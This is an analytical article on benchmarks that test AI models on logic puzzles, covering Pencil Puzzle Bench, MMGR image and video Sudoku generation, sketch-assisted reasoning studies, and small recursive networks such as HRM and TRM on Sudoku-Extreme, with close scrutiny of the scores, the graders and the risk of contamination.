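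Agentic runs also test persistence, which is a different ability from seeing the answer in the outlines. The median run took 29 turns and 17 minutes, and the longest took 1,221 turns. If a model tries to stop early, the software replies "Not done yet, keep going!!" and the attempt continues until the model solves the puzzle, gives up or reaches 5,000 moves. In one successful run that Approximate Labs highlights, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 214 tool calls and restarted 62 times before it solved a LITS puzzle.

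The rule check may still account for much of the gain. Waugh didn't test a version in which a model could make moves and see the board but couldn't ask what was wrong with it, so the results don't show how much the check contributed. The agentic score is best read as a measure of how well a model can search with a reliable checker. That ability is useful, and programmers work in a similar way when they run tests on their code, but the score is weaker evidence of how well a model would do on problems without such a checker.

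### Requests that never came back

At the highest effort, 132 of GPT-5.2's 300 single-shot requests ended in an error such as a timeout, 87 produced a wrong solution, and 81 produced a correct one. The error rate was 44%, although the text of Waugh's paper gives 35%. All the errors came after one to four hours, most of them between two and three, which suggests that the provider's servers cut off requests that ran too long.

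So the 27.0% solve rate reflects both the model and the service. Among requests that returned an answer, the model solved 81 of 168, or 48%. This probably overstates its ability, since the puzzles that took it longest were presumably among the hardest. The high-effort setting lost only three requests and solved 62 puzzles, so it is hard to judge how much better the highest setting reasons.

The timeouts also affect the comparison between modes, because agentic mode divides the work into many shorter requests, each less likely to hit a limit of two or three hours. Some of GPT-5.2's 30 additional solves may be puzzles on which its single-shot request timed out. But agentic runs often failed too. GPT-5.2 lost 29 of its 84 runs that way, and only eight others ended without a solution.

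For some models, the errors make the agentic score meaningless. Qwen3.5-397B has a listed score of 0.0%, but all 30 of its runs ended in errors at no recorded cost, so it may never have attempted a puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking had nine successes, one ordinary failure and 20 errors. Excluding the errors would give it a score of 90%, which is surely too high, because the software prompts a struggling model to continue until something stops it.

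### Which puzzles are hard

The best model on each variety solved between all and almost none of the 15 puzzles. The single-shot counts below follow The Aggregate Digest, and the last column counts puzzles that the best model solved in either mode:

| Variety | Best single-shot (of 15) | Best in either mode (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Norinori | 14 | 15 |
| Shikaku (division into rectangles) | 12 | 13 |
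| LITS | 8 | 11 |
| Hitori | 10 | 10 |
| Sudoku | 3 | 5 |
| Kurodoko | 1 | 4 |
| Heyawake | 0 | 1 |

Region puzzles appear at both ends of this list, so outlined areas don't make a puzzle hard by themselves. Connectedness, which matters in Heyawake but not in Norinori, doesn't fully explain the difference either. Hitori, Kurodoko and Heyawake all forbid shaded cells from touching and require the unshaded cells to connect, yet the best scores on them were 67%, 27% and 7%. Something else must contribute, perhaps Heyawake's long-range rule about room borders or how much each kind of clue reveals.

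With only 15 puzzles per variety, many of these differences are uncertain. The 95% interval for Sudoku (5 out of 15) is about 15% to 58%, which overlaps with the interval for LITS (11 out of 15) of about 48% to 89%. The difference between Norinori (80% to 100%) and Heyawake (1% to 30%) is almost certainly real, because their intervals are far apart. Picking the best of 51 models for each variety also raises the figures a little.

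The last column combines the two modes unevenly. Even the three models with expanded agentic runs attempted only three Heyawake puzzles in that mode, so GPT-5.2's single success there is one of three agentic attempts as well as one of 15 puzzles overall. For Sudoku, GPT-5.2 solved three puzzles in single-shot mode and another two of the three available in agentic mode. The 33.3% that Waugh cites to show how hard Sudoku remains would probably have been higher if the model had attempted all 15 puzzles with the checker.

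Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, noticed the same unevenness. In the part of the test they used, the seven language models they compared had retried in agentic mode only 9.6% of the puzzles they had failed in single-shot mode. As of early 2026, none of these general-purpose models had solved any of the seven 10×10 Heyawake puzzles in either mode. A network with 7 million parameters, which Sghaier and colleagues had trained on this kind of puzzle, solved six of them.

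Designers posted these puzzles for people to solve, but Waugh didn't measure how many people can solve them or how long they take, so there are no human scores for comparison. A 33% solve rate on Sudoku could be well below a regular solver's, or close to it if the five longest puzzles are very hard.

Waugh also looked for features that predict how often models solve a puzzle. The number of required moves, which was the basis for selecting short, medium and long puzzles, is a weak predictor. Its adjusted R² is 0.092, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in solve rates. The compressibility of the solution is a much better predictor, with an adjusted R² of 0.385.

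Waugh measured compressibility by writing the solution as a list of moves, compressing it with zlib, a standard program, and dividing the compressed size by the original size. Zlib replaces repeated text with short references, so a solution with many repeated patterns shrinks a lot. The proposed explanation is that a model can extend a regular pattern once it has found part of it, whereas an irregular solution requires a new decision at every step.

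Compressibility adds predictive power beyond a puzzle's variety. Variety alone explains about 24% of the variation, and a model that combines variety with compressibility and grid size explains 62%. Most of the predictive power must therefore come from differences between puzzles of the same variety.

The explanation is less well supported. Under Waugh's definition, a repetitive solution has a low compression ratio, but the paper's discussion treats high ratios as the sign of repetition. R² is the same whether the relationship is positive or negative, so it can't show which puzzles were easier. The direction matters because very short texts hardly compress, which gives them high ratios. If the puzzles with high ratios were easier, the reason may be that their solutions were short, an effect that a straight-line fit to the number of moves would partly miss. Comparing puzzles with equally long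 solutions would test this.

Compressibility also describes the finished answer, so it can help an evaluator sort puzzles but not help a solver find the next move. It defines difficulty differently from methods that count a program's guesses or list the deductions a person needs.

### From 56% to 97.6%

As of March 2026, about half of the 300 puzzles (49%) remained unsolved by any model, and the best agentic score was GPT-5.2's 56.0%. Later in the year, an aggregator of benchmark results listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 97.6%. That figure almost certainly refers to the agentic set, because it equals 82 out of 84. If each puzzle counts once, it can't come from the full test, where 292 correct answers would give 97.3% and 293 would give 97.7%, and it doesn't fit a set of 30 or 60 either.

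On that reading, the number of unsolved puzzles fell from 37 to two within a year, and the set is now too easy to rank the strongest models. A score of 82 out of 84 has a 95% interval of about 92% to 99%, so a later model that solved all 84 would not be measurably better.

Some of the improvement may come from greater reliability. GPT-5.2 lost 29 agentic runs to errors, and would have scored 76 out of 84, or 90%, if it had solved all of them. Claude Fable 5 can have lost at most two this way. The percentages don't show how many of those 29 puzzles GPT-5.2 was close to solving.

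The 97.6% also does not show how well models do in a single shot. In June 2026, models from the March study were still at the top of all 20 single-shot lists in The Aggregate Digest, and the top model on Heyawake had a score of zero. As with Sudoku-Bench, the lists may be out of date.

Contamination is a more serious question for the new score than for the old ones. Waugh argued that models were unlikely to have seen the solutions, because people on puzz.link share puzzles for others to solve and consider it rude to post the answers. That is a sensible reason to think people haven't posted many solutions, but anyone with the links could generate them with a solver, as Waugh did for the whole collection.

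The scores themselves are better evidence that the models of March 2026 weren't simply recalling answers at their stronger reasoning settings. A model that had memorised solutions should be able to recite them with little reasoning, but GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off and Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking each solved only one puzzle in 300.

Since then, the solutions have become public. According to Waugh's software documentation, every puzzle in the downloadable collection comes with the full list of moves that solves it. The collection includes the 300 test puzzles. *Resample the Answer* (2026), a study of small networks, describes removing 90 of them from the public data before training on six of the varieties. A less careful developer might leave them in, especially since the documentation's example code for reinforcement learning loads the test set. Recordings of the agentic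 runs, including the successful ones, are also online.

None of this shows that Claude Fable 5 trained on the puzzles. A large improvement in long, self-correcting work would also explain its score. Running it on the same puzzles in single-shot mode with reasoning turned off would be an easy check. A high score would suggest that the model remembered the puzzles or did a good deal of reasoning that it doesn't write down. Testing it on puzzles posted after its training data ended would be more conclusive, and the website regularly adds new ones.

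Like Sudoku-Bench, Pencil Puzzle Bench gave models the boards as text, so its scores don't measure whether a model can read a puzzle from an image. In agentic mode, models could also request an SVG file, which describes a drawing in code, but they received it as text. Waugh notes that the same files could be converted to ordinary images for a multimodal version. The region puzzles could be considerably harder in that version, because the text boards mark every border explicitly.

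## MMGR and models that draw the solution

In Pencil Puzzle Bench, a model that had solved a puzzle could still fail by clicking in the wrong column. Image generators don't have to click, because they return a picture of the finished grid. *MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such pictures are correct. Its Sudoku task, one of ten in the benchmark, has 300 puzzles, 50 for each combination of grid size (4×4 or 9×9) and difficulty (easy, medium or hard). The paper tested five image generators and three video generators, which return a clip of the grid being filled in.

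Unlike a person, who writes only in the blank cells of a Sudoku, an image generator redraws the whole picture, including the gridlines and the given digits. It can therefore introduce errors in cells that were already filled in.

### Grading a drawn grid

Here is a 4×4 puzzle that *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026), a benchmark for video models, uses as the opening frame of a clip:

```
3 . | 2 .
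4 2 | 1 .
----+----
1 4 | 3 .
. . | 4 1
```

The solution is 3124/4213/1432/2341. Suppose a generator draws this instead:

```
3 1 | 2 4
4 2 | 1 3
----+----
1 4 | 3 2
3 2 | 4 1
```

All ten givens are in place, and every row and every box holds four different digits. Only the column rule is broken, by two 3s in column 1 and two 2s in column 2, which most people would miss at first glance.

Cai and colleagues check whether the model changed any of the given digits (it changed none here), what share of the rows, columns and boxes break a rule (2 of 12, or 17%), and what share of the originally blank cells hold the right digit (4 of 6, or 67%). The overall score is 1 if all three results are perfect and 0 otherwise, so this grid gets 0.

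The check on the givens rejects legal grids that solve a different puzzle. For example, it rejects 4123/3214/1432/2341 because the first column starts with 4, 3, while this puzzle's starts with 3, 4.

To apply these checks, a program cleans up the image, cuts it into equal cells and runs optical character recognition (OCR) on each one. A slightly shifted grid or an odd-looking 7 can therefore cause the program to mark a correct drawing wrong. By the whole-board formula used for SATNet, a program that reads 99% of digits correctly would pass 85% of perfect 4×4 drawings but only 44% of perfect 9×9 ones.

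For video, the program reads every frame, up to 192 for Google's Veo-3 and 360 for OpenAI's Sora-2. It checks the rules and the blank cells only in the last frame, but it fails the whole clip if a given changes in any frame. If the program had even a 0.1% chance of misreading a given in each frame, it would fail about 17% of flawless 192-frame clips.

### Results by model and grid size

These are the shares of puzzles with a perfect overall score, according to the OCR program:

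| Generator | 4×4 easy | 4×4 medium | 4×4 hard | 9×9, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-banana (image) | 32.8% | 13.6% | 5.2% | 0% |
| GPT-image-1.5 (image) | 22.7% | 10.7% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Nano-banana Pro (image) | 14.0% | 10.0% | 18.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-image (image) | 7.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Qwen-image (image) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Veo-3, Sora-2, Wan-2.2 (video) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

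Nano-banana had the best summary score, 8.6%, which averages its 4×4 results with three zeros for the 9×9 grids. Two language models that answered in text did far better on the Sudoku task, with 65.5% for Gemini 3 Flash and 63.8% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The video models did poorly. In Veo-3's last frames, between 25% and 28% of the initially blank cells in 4×4 grids held the right digit, compared with the 25% expected from random digits from 1 to 4. About 17% of its 4×4 clips included digits outside that range.

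The clips look like somebody solving a puzzle. Cai and colleagues describe one in which Veo-3 replaces a correct 2 with a 3, then a second later removes a conflict by changing a 4 to a 2. They also measure "action reflection", which is meant to capture step-by-step solving. A clip passes if the digits change gradually and at least 20% of the frames contain a change. Veo-3 passed this test on 86% to 94% of the 9×9 puzzles, even though it broke nearly every rule.

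This measure probably rewards flicker. The 4×4 puzzle above has six blanks, so a clip that wrote each digit once without flicker would change the grid in about six frames, but a 192-frame clip needs changes in 39 frames to pass. However, action reflection doesn't count towards the OCR program's overall score.

A model's score can understate its ability to solve a puzzle if the model changes the givens. GPT-image-1.5 altered at least one given in 63% of its easy 4×4 grids and solved 22.7% of the puzzles. Cai and colleagues call this combination paradoxical. When the model kept all the givens, it filled in the rest of the grid correctly about 62% of the time, so it may have had more trouble copying these puzzles than solving them.

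### Two graders that disagree

Cai and colleagues also had a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade the outputs. Its results for Nano-banana Pro on easy 4×4 puzzles are hard to reconcile with those of the OCR program:

| | OCR program | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Givens changed | 0% | 35.3% |
| Rows, columns and boxes that break a rule | 42.5% | 1.3% |
| Blank cells filled correctly | 87.4% | 97.1% |
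| Perfect overall score | 14.0% | 0% |

Neither column makes sense by itself. Cai and colleagues say Gemini gave a score of zero because the givens had been changed, but by their definition about 65% of the pictures had no changed givens. Gemini also gave the ordinary Nano-banana 0% on easy 4×4 puzzles, although the paper's examples include a grid that Nano-banana completed perfectly.

The OCR figures are inconsistent. A wrong digit can break at most its own row, column and box, which are 3 of the 12 groups. A 4×4 Sudoku with one solution needs at least four givens, so it has at most 12 blanks. An error rate of 12.6% in those blanks therefore gives at most about 1.5 wrong digits per grid, which can break at most 38% of the groups. The program reported 42.5% of groups broken, so either it misread some givens or the generator changed them, although the same table lists no changed givens.

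On Qwen-image's 9×9 grids, Gemini marked 72% to 74% of the blank cells as correct, and the OCR program about 0.1%.

People agreed with the OCR program on every Sudoku clip they checked, but the clips came only from the video models, which failed every puzzle. A grader that rejected everything would have agreed just as well. The check therefore doesn't show which of the two graders to trust, and the image generators' 4×4 scores are very uncertain. Their failure on 9×9 grids is more certain, since both graders gave every image generator 0% there.

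### What a picture can show that text can't

A drawn answer tests whether a model can change one part of a picture and leave the rest alone, as editing a floor plan or circuit diagram also requires. A text answer hardly tests this, because copying the puzzle's given values as text is trivial. Drawing also suits puzzles whose solution is a shape, such as a loop or a set of shaded cells, since the model doesn't have to turn the shape into coordinates.

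Video can also show the order of the moves. The Sudoku grading template in *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) has separate scores for how stable the grid and givens stay, how often the intermediate grids follow the rules, how far the moves advance towards the known solution, and how clear the images are. Scoring progress against the solution could catch the dead-end moves that Pencil Puzzle Bench's checker misses. As in Sudoku-Bench's multi-step mode, though, a model may not place the digits in the order it worked them out.

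Some of the difficulty lies in keeping the video stable rather than in solving the Sudoku. The sample prompt in *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025), another video benchmark, specifies a locked camera with no zoom or pan. The sample board has 71 of 81 cells filled, so a model that gets it wrong is more likely to have altered the given digits than to have missed a deduction.

### Newer image generators

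By September 2026, drawing a correct 4×4 Sudoku was no longer out of reach. *GenPuzzle* tested three newer image generators on 78 such puzzles and on 150 nonograms, in which numbers beside each row and column give the lengths of the runs of cells to shade. The scores are out of 100:

| Generator | 4×4 Sudoku | Nonograms |
|---|---|---|
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 96.2 | 49.8 |
| Nano Banana 2.0 | 72.2 | 36.9 |
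| GPT Image 2 | 60.3 | 29.1 |

No whole number of puzzles out of 78 gives 72.2%, so these scores must include partial credit and aren't strictly solve rates. All six are consistent with a scheme that awards credit in thirds. If that scheme was used, Seedream drew between 69 and 75 of the 78 Sudokus perfectly.

Part of the improvement since MMGR may come from the grading. In *GenPuzzle*, the grids are transcribed before a program checks the givens and the rules. The scores come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, chosen because it agreed best with human graders. Across all 12 kinds of task, its average scores differed from the human ones by 5.7 points. *GenPuzzle* also uses different puzzles and has no 9×9 grids, so there is no newer result to compare with the hardest part of Cai and colleagues' test.

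A finished picture often can't show what went wrong, although *GenPuzzle* describes its failures as easy to diagnose. The 3 in the bottom-left corner of the faulty grid above could come from a bad deduction, or the generator could have had the right digits and drawn two of them in the wrong order. Asking the same model for the solution in text would help distinguish these causes.

### Whether sketches help a model reason

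People also draw on the way to an answer, for example by noting candidate digits in the corner of a cell. In *PuzzleWorld*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded that models fail at puzzles partly because they lack this ability, along with short-sighted reasoning and too much reliance on language. They collected 667 puzzles in the style of puzzlehunts, where the solver gets no instructions and has to work out what the task is. The best model solved 18% and got 40% of the intermediate steps right, about the level of a human novice. The conclusion about sketching comes from an analysis of failed attempts, so it doesn't show that the models would have done better if they could sketch.

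Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2025; CVPR 2026) tested part of this in *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* by giving models the drawings. They wrote 546 problems of 20 types, none of them Sudoku, for which a sketch should help. Each model answered in three conditions: with only the picture and the question, with an instruction to reason in text, and with intermediate drawings that people had made for that problem.

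GPT-5 scored 16.5% with only the question, 17.2% with text reasoning and 25.9% with the drawings. Across all models, the drawings raised the average from 12.2% to 16.3%, which Zhou and colleagues report as a relative gain of 33.7%. Most of the benefit was in physics problems, where the average for closed models rose from 20.6% to 40.0%. On the spatial and logical puzzles it rose only from 9.5% to 10.5%.

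The supplement to *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* adds newer models and shows how uneven the effect of drawings is. GPT-5.2 correctly predicted which pocket a billiard ball would enter 23.8% of the time without drawings and 100% of the time with them. In the task most like a region puzzle, a model must tile a square with outlined pieces and give the coordinates of a circle on each piece. All 24 models scored zero on it in all three conditions, though the test is also harsh because every coordinate must be right.

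The supplied drawings sometimes contain much of the solution. In one problem, the model has to imagine the tightest outline around each of two sets of points, then count the red dots where the outlines overlap. The drawing shows both outlines, so the model only has to count. The gains therefore show that models can use a good sketch, but give little evidence of whether they can make one.

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lets models direct their own drawings on 1,200 problems. The model specifies a mark, such as a line or a highlighted region, and a separate renderer adds it to the picture and returns the result. In one control, the model plans the marks but never receives the marked picture. In another, the renderer returns a plausible but wrong drawing.

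| Model | Text reasoning | Marks planned, not drawn | Marks drawn | Wrong marks drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

Drawing gave no model a clear advantage over reasoning in text, and GPT-5.5's overall score fell by more than five points. On the 100 spatial puzzles, its score fell from 69% to 41%, slightly below the 45% it scored when the pictures had wrong marks. The models used the pictures, since wrong marks lowered every model's overall score.

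Yan and colleagues identify the renderer as the clearest bottleneck. The models nearly always specified a relevant mark, but the drawings matched those specifications much less closely, scoring about 0.6 out of 1 on average. Better rendering might not be enough, because even when the drawing fully matched the specification, seeing it changed accuracy by only about one point in either direction compared with planning the same kind of mark without drawing it. A mark the model chose may add little to the information it already had, whereas the sketches in Zhou and colleagues' study came from people who knew how to solve the problem.

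## Small networks that solve Sudoku and little else

The network that solved six of Pencil Puzzle Bench's seven 10×10 Heyawake puzzles has 7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and belongs to a family of very small networks built for grids. The family became widely known in June 2025, when Wang, Li and colleagues published *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. Their network, HRM, has 27 million parameters, whereas large language models have billions. After training on 1,000 Sudokus and altered copies of them, it solved more than half of a very hard test set on which leading language models scored zero. The trained network can't take any input except a Sudoku grid.

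### Sudoku-Extreme

Wang, Li and colleagues also built the test set, Sudoku-Extreme. They compiled about 4.25 million puzzles, roughly 27% from easier collections and the rest from collections that Sudoku enthusiasts consider exceptionally hard. They kept a tenth for testing and made sure that no test puzzle was a disguised copy of a training puzzle. To measure difficulty, they counted how often a fast solver called tdoku had to backtrack. It averaged 22 backtracks per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for handmade puzzles from Sudoku-Bench.

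In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau published *Less is More* (2025), which introduced a smaller and simpler network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). These are the scores in that paper:

| System | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme solved |
|---|---|---|
| TRM | 5 million | 87.4% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% |
| Plain transformer, same training puzzles as HRM | 27 million | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.0% |
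| o3-mini (high), Claude 3.7 (8K context) | not disclosed | 0.0% |

Other groups have confirmed the main results. Karasawa and Ichikawa measured 55.08% for HRM on the full test set, and Sghaier and colleagues trained a TRM that reached 87.28%.

The "nearly perfect performance" on complex Sudokus reported in the HRM paper's abstract came from a network trained on all 3.8 million training puzzles. When trained on 1,000 puzzles, HRM fails on almost half the test. The abstract is easy to misread because it mentions 1,000 training samples before it gives the near-perfect result.

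The networks also had more to learn from than the 1,000 original puzzles. Relabelling the digits or swapping the top three rows with the middle three keeps a Sudoku valid. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 shuffled copies of each puzzle, so TRM had about a million boards. The shuffling also shows the network which changes preserve a puzzle's logic, something it would otherwise have to discover.

In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on shuffled copies helps another small network, with 800,000 parameters. The share of its answers that were wrong rose from 0.0003% to 3.5% when they left out the copies, even though the solving procedure still shuffled each test board. When they removed that shuffling too, the network solved only 31.6% of the test puzzles, because it had memorised the training set.

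### How the network revises a grid

TRM works with the puzzle (x), its current draft of the whole solution (y), and a scratch state (z) that holds intermediate results. Each consists of a list of numbers for every cell. The network updates z six times, each time using x, y and the current z, and then computes a new y from the old y and z. Three rounds of these seven updates make up one improvement step. TRM runs 16 steps on each test puzzle, so the same two-layer network performs 16 × 3 × 7 = 336 updates. TRM's answer is the most probable digit for each cell of the last draft.

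During training, the program compares the draft with the solution after every improvement step and adjusts the network to reduce the error. It then passes y and z on to the next step, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it has reached. A second output estimates the probability that the draft is correct. If that probability is high enough, training moves on to another puzzle.

HRM runs a similar loop with two four-layer networks. One updates more often than the other, which Wang, Li and colleagues compare to brain regions working at different speeds. Neither design contains the rules of Sudoku or protects the given digits, and Ren and Liu (2026) point out in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that HRM can overwrite those digits.

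### Why revision suits Sudoku

A language model writes its answer one token at a time and can't go back to change a digit. In the 4×4 Sudoku with four givens from the first section, the top row starts with a 1 and a blank. The blank has to be a 2, but that follows only from digits further down the board. A model writing in reading order must fill this cell before it writes any of those digits. If it writes a 4, the puzzle can no longer be solved. TRM could have a 4 there in an early draft and replace it after the cells below have stopped changing.

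Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that a single incorrect token can make a whole answer wrong. A model that fills each of the roughly 56 blanks on a Sudoku-Extreme board correctly 99% of the time would solve only about 57% of the grids, by the whole-board formula used for SATNet.

Language models can get around this by working out the solution in their written reasoning before they answer. This takes many tokens, and the reasoning can contain mistakes, but writing in order doesn't make the puzzle impossible.

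Producing all the cells together isn't enough by itself either. The plain transformer in the table does this in a single pass and solved no puzzles, and training it on the full 3.8 million raised its score to only 16.9%. Repeated revision seems to explain the higher scores. Davis and colleagues' network normally passes each board through its layers 16 times before eliminating any digits. When it was trained with a single pass instead, its score fell from 99.9% to 48%.

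The scores of zero for language models are out of date. Davis and colleagues report, in a revised version of their paper from late 2026, that current frontier models solve between 44% and 68% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles without fine-tuning on them. In the same paper, the released HRM network solves 55.4% and a public reproduction of TRM solves 79.5%, so the best general model has overtaken HRM.

*Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) took the early 2025 models' scores of zero as a sign that Sudoku-Extreme tests "a fundamentally different axis" from the abilities of general-purpose reasoning models. Newer models' higher scores make that hard to maintain, because they show that the zeros were not a fixed limit on what general models can do.

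### The Nikoli comparison

In March 2026, Karasawa and Ichikawa of the Japanese company Insight Edge tested HRM on puzzles from a different source, the 100 handmade Sudokus that Nikoli had supplied for Sudoku-Bench. They ran the public version of HRM trained on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. They also gave the 100 Sudokus to three language models without tools, in Sudoku-Bench's single-shot mode and in a version of its multi-step mode with one digit per turn.

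| Model | Whole grid | One digit per turn |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 98% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1% |

When placing one digit per turn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.87 correct digits out of about 56 before it made a mistake or stopped, and Gemini averaged 0.60.

HRM probably didn't reach 98% by memorising boards. Karasawa and Ichikawa found none of the Nikoli boards among the roughly 3.83 million puzzles of Sudoku-Extreme. They compared the boards as strings of digits, which would miss a relabelled copy, but such copies are unlikely because Nikoli made these puzzles by hand for Sudoku-Bench.

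The language models' scores are less informative. Karasawa and Ichikawa capped responses at 8,192 tokens. Gemini kept reaching that limit, so they removed it for Gemini's whole-grid test, which raised its score from 0% to 2%. They mention turning on extended thinking only for Gemini, so the Claude models probably answered without it. All three models date from 2025, and given the newer results on Sudoku-Extreme, a current model would probably do far better.

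HRM did much better on the Nikoli puzzles than on Sudoku-Extreme, although the boards in both sets have about 56 blanks on average. It also needed fewer steps, averaging 3.3 on the Nikoli puzzles it solved and 5.6 on those it solved from a sample of Sudoku-Extreme. Karasawa and Ichikawa conclude that the Nikoli puzzles are hard for people to solve by logic but require little search, which fits the low backtrack count for Sudoku-Bench.

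This complicates Sakana AI's case for using handmade puzzles, which was that they require more varied kinds of reasoning. A person may need several techniques to finish one, but HRM needed only a procedure learned from other Sudokus, most of them collected because they were hard to solve by search.

### Which parts of the design matter

Independent tests suggest that the two-speed hierarchy contributes little to HRM's performance, although Wang, Li and colleagues present it as the key to the model. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slower network and made the other one eight layers deep. This version did as well as the original on Sudoku or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

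ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, reached a similar conclusion on its own puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of before-and-after grids and applies it to a new grid. Its paper *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained by the same process, came within about five percentage points of HRM. The outer loop of revisions mattered much more. Adding one revision raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it.

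HRM's loop improved its ARC-AGI results mostly through training, rather than through extra passes when solving each puzzle. A network trained with up to 16 passes did over 15 points better than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass at test time.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests on Sudoku-Extreme show that the inner updates can matter too, if the training makes good use of them. HRM's training traces each error back through only the last update of each of its two networks. TRM scored 56.5% when limited in a similar way, and 87.4% when errors were traced through a full round of seven updates. The score fell to 79.5% when the network had four layers instead of two, with fewer updates to keep the amount of computation similar, probably because the larger network overfitted the small training set.

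Transformers normally use self-attention, which recalculates for each input how strongly the positions should influence one another. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced it with learned connections between fixed positions, which raised the Sudoku score from 74.7% to 87.4%. This was one of the most useful changes, and it suits Sudoku in particular because the rows, columns and boxes never move. The same design trained on 30×30 mazes solved none of the test mazes, while the version with self-attention solved 85.3%.

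### What the networks learn

Ren and Liu found that HRM can solve hard Sudokus but sometimes fails on nearly finished ones. They erased one row or one cell from completed grids. HRM often found the answer and then changed it to a wrong one, and it kept a stable solution on only about 75% of these puzzles. In some cases it never filled in the single missing cell correctly. Adding partly solved boards to the training data fixed the problem, so the failures came from a gap in that data. A solver that had learned the rules in general form would not have needed the extra examples.

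On hard puzzles, HRM's error tends to stay level for many steps and then drop to zero almost at once, or HRM settles on a wrong grid and stays there. Ren and Liu found signs that these wrong grids break fewer rules than similar grids, which would explain why small revisions don't lead out of them. They describe the process as "guessing" more than reasoning.

HRM and TRM both score higher when they make several attempts at each puzzle. When Ren and Liu gave HRM nine relabelled copies of each puzzle and took a vote, its score rose from 55.0% to 73.2%. Relabelling doesn't change the logic, so HRM's success depends partly on which digit stands for what. With two further techniques, the score reached 96.9%. Sghaier and colleagues raised TRM's score from 87.28% to 98.75% by adding random noise to its scratch state. They ran 100 noisy attempts per puzzle and used TRM's own estimate of correctness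 to choose the answer.

"Guessing" may be too dismissive, since conventional solvers also guess and filling cells at random would not solve half of Sudoku-Extreme. But the word fits in that the networks show no chain of deductions. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that reasoning in hidden states removes the most accessible audit trail, so evaluators can't read the steps as they can read a language model's written reasoning.

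A network can perform perfectly in training and still have only partly learned to solve Sudoku. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), two related networks solved every training puzzle but fewer than 73% of new ones.

### What this implies about a Sudoku score

A high Sudoku score is not sufficient evidence of general reasoning, even when a network learned the skill from examples. HRM and TRM learned it this way, as SATNet did with symbolic boards, yet neither HRM nor TRM can do anything else without new training. A conventional solver also has the skill without the general ability, but one could object that a programmer supplied its reasoning.

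A general model's Sudoku score can still be evidence of general reasoning ability. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely a model would be to get the same score without that ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of general models with strong reasoning would pass some Sudoku test, and 20% of those with weak reasoning would. A pass then multiplies the odds that a general model reasons well by 90/20, or 4.5. A network trained only on Sudokus would pass about equally often whether its general reasoning was strong or weak, so its pass leaves those odds almost unchanged.

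The argument therefore depends on how much practice a general model has had. If its developer trained it on millions of generated Sudokus, the 20% would rise towards 90% and a pass would mean much less. Outsiders usually can't check this, because developers rarely publish their training data.

A model that scores poorly on Sudoku may do better on other reasoning tests. In 2025, o3-mini scored zero on Sudoku-Extreme but 34.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of ARC Prize's test, close to the 40.3% scored by the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). HRM needed a separately trained network for each test. On ARC-AGI, it could attempt only tasks whose identifying labels it had seen in training. When ARC Prize trained it on just the example grids from the test tasks, its score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of its performance came from practice on those examples.

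Defenders of these networks can argue that learning so much from so few examples is notable. HRM learned from 1,000 puzzles what a plain transformer of the same size failed to learn from 3.8 million. ARC Prize calls networks of this kind extremely small for their performance on its tests. It gave TRM first place in its 2025 paper awards for reaching about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

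That is a good reason to take the training method seriously. The method could be widely useful even if every network it produces can do only one thing. But its efficiency depends partly on the shuffled copies, which a person had to design for each kind of puzzle.

Davis and colleagues' network learns to solve Sudoku much as a conventional solver does, eliminating digits and guessing when it gets stuck. Trained on 1,000 puzzles and their shuffled copies, it solved 99.999% of Sudoku-Extreme. But a simple adaptation to ARC-AGI, where each task has its own rule to infer, reached only about 36%, and searching for longer didn't help.

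A single network can learn several types of puzzle. Sghaier and colleagues trained one on six of the types in Pencil Puzzle Bench, using about 99,000 examples, including altered copies. It solved 91.2% of the test puzzles they reported, which covered five of the types, while the best language model of early 2026 solved 34.7% in a single response. They tested the network only on types it had trained on, so their results don't show whether learning six types made a seventh easier.

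## Training on puzzles and testing on other tasks

Several teams have trained general models on puzzles and then tested them on new types of puzzle and on tasks that aren't puzzles. If Sudoku or Star Battle exercises an ability useful for geometry or reading charts, practice on the puzzle should also raise scores on those tasks. Researchers use the term "transfer" for improvement on tasks a model wasn't trained on.

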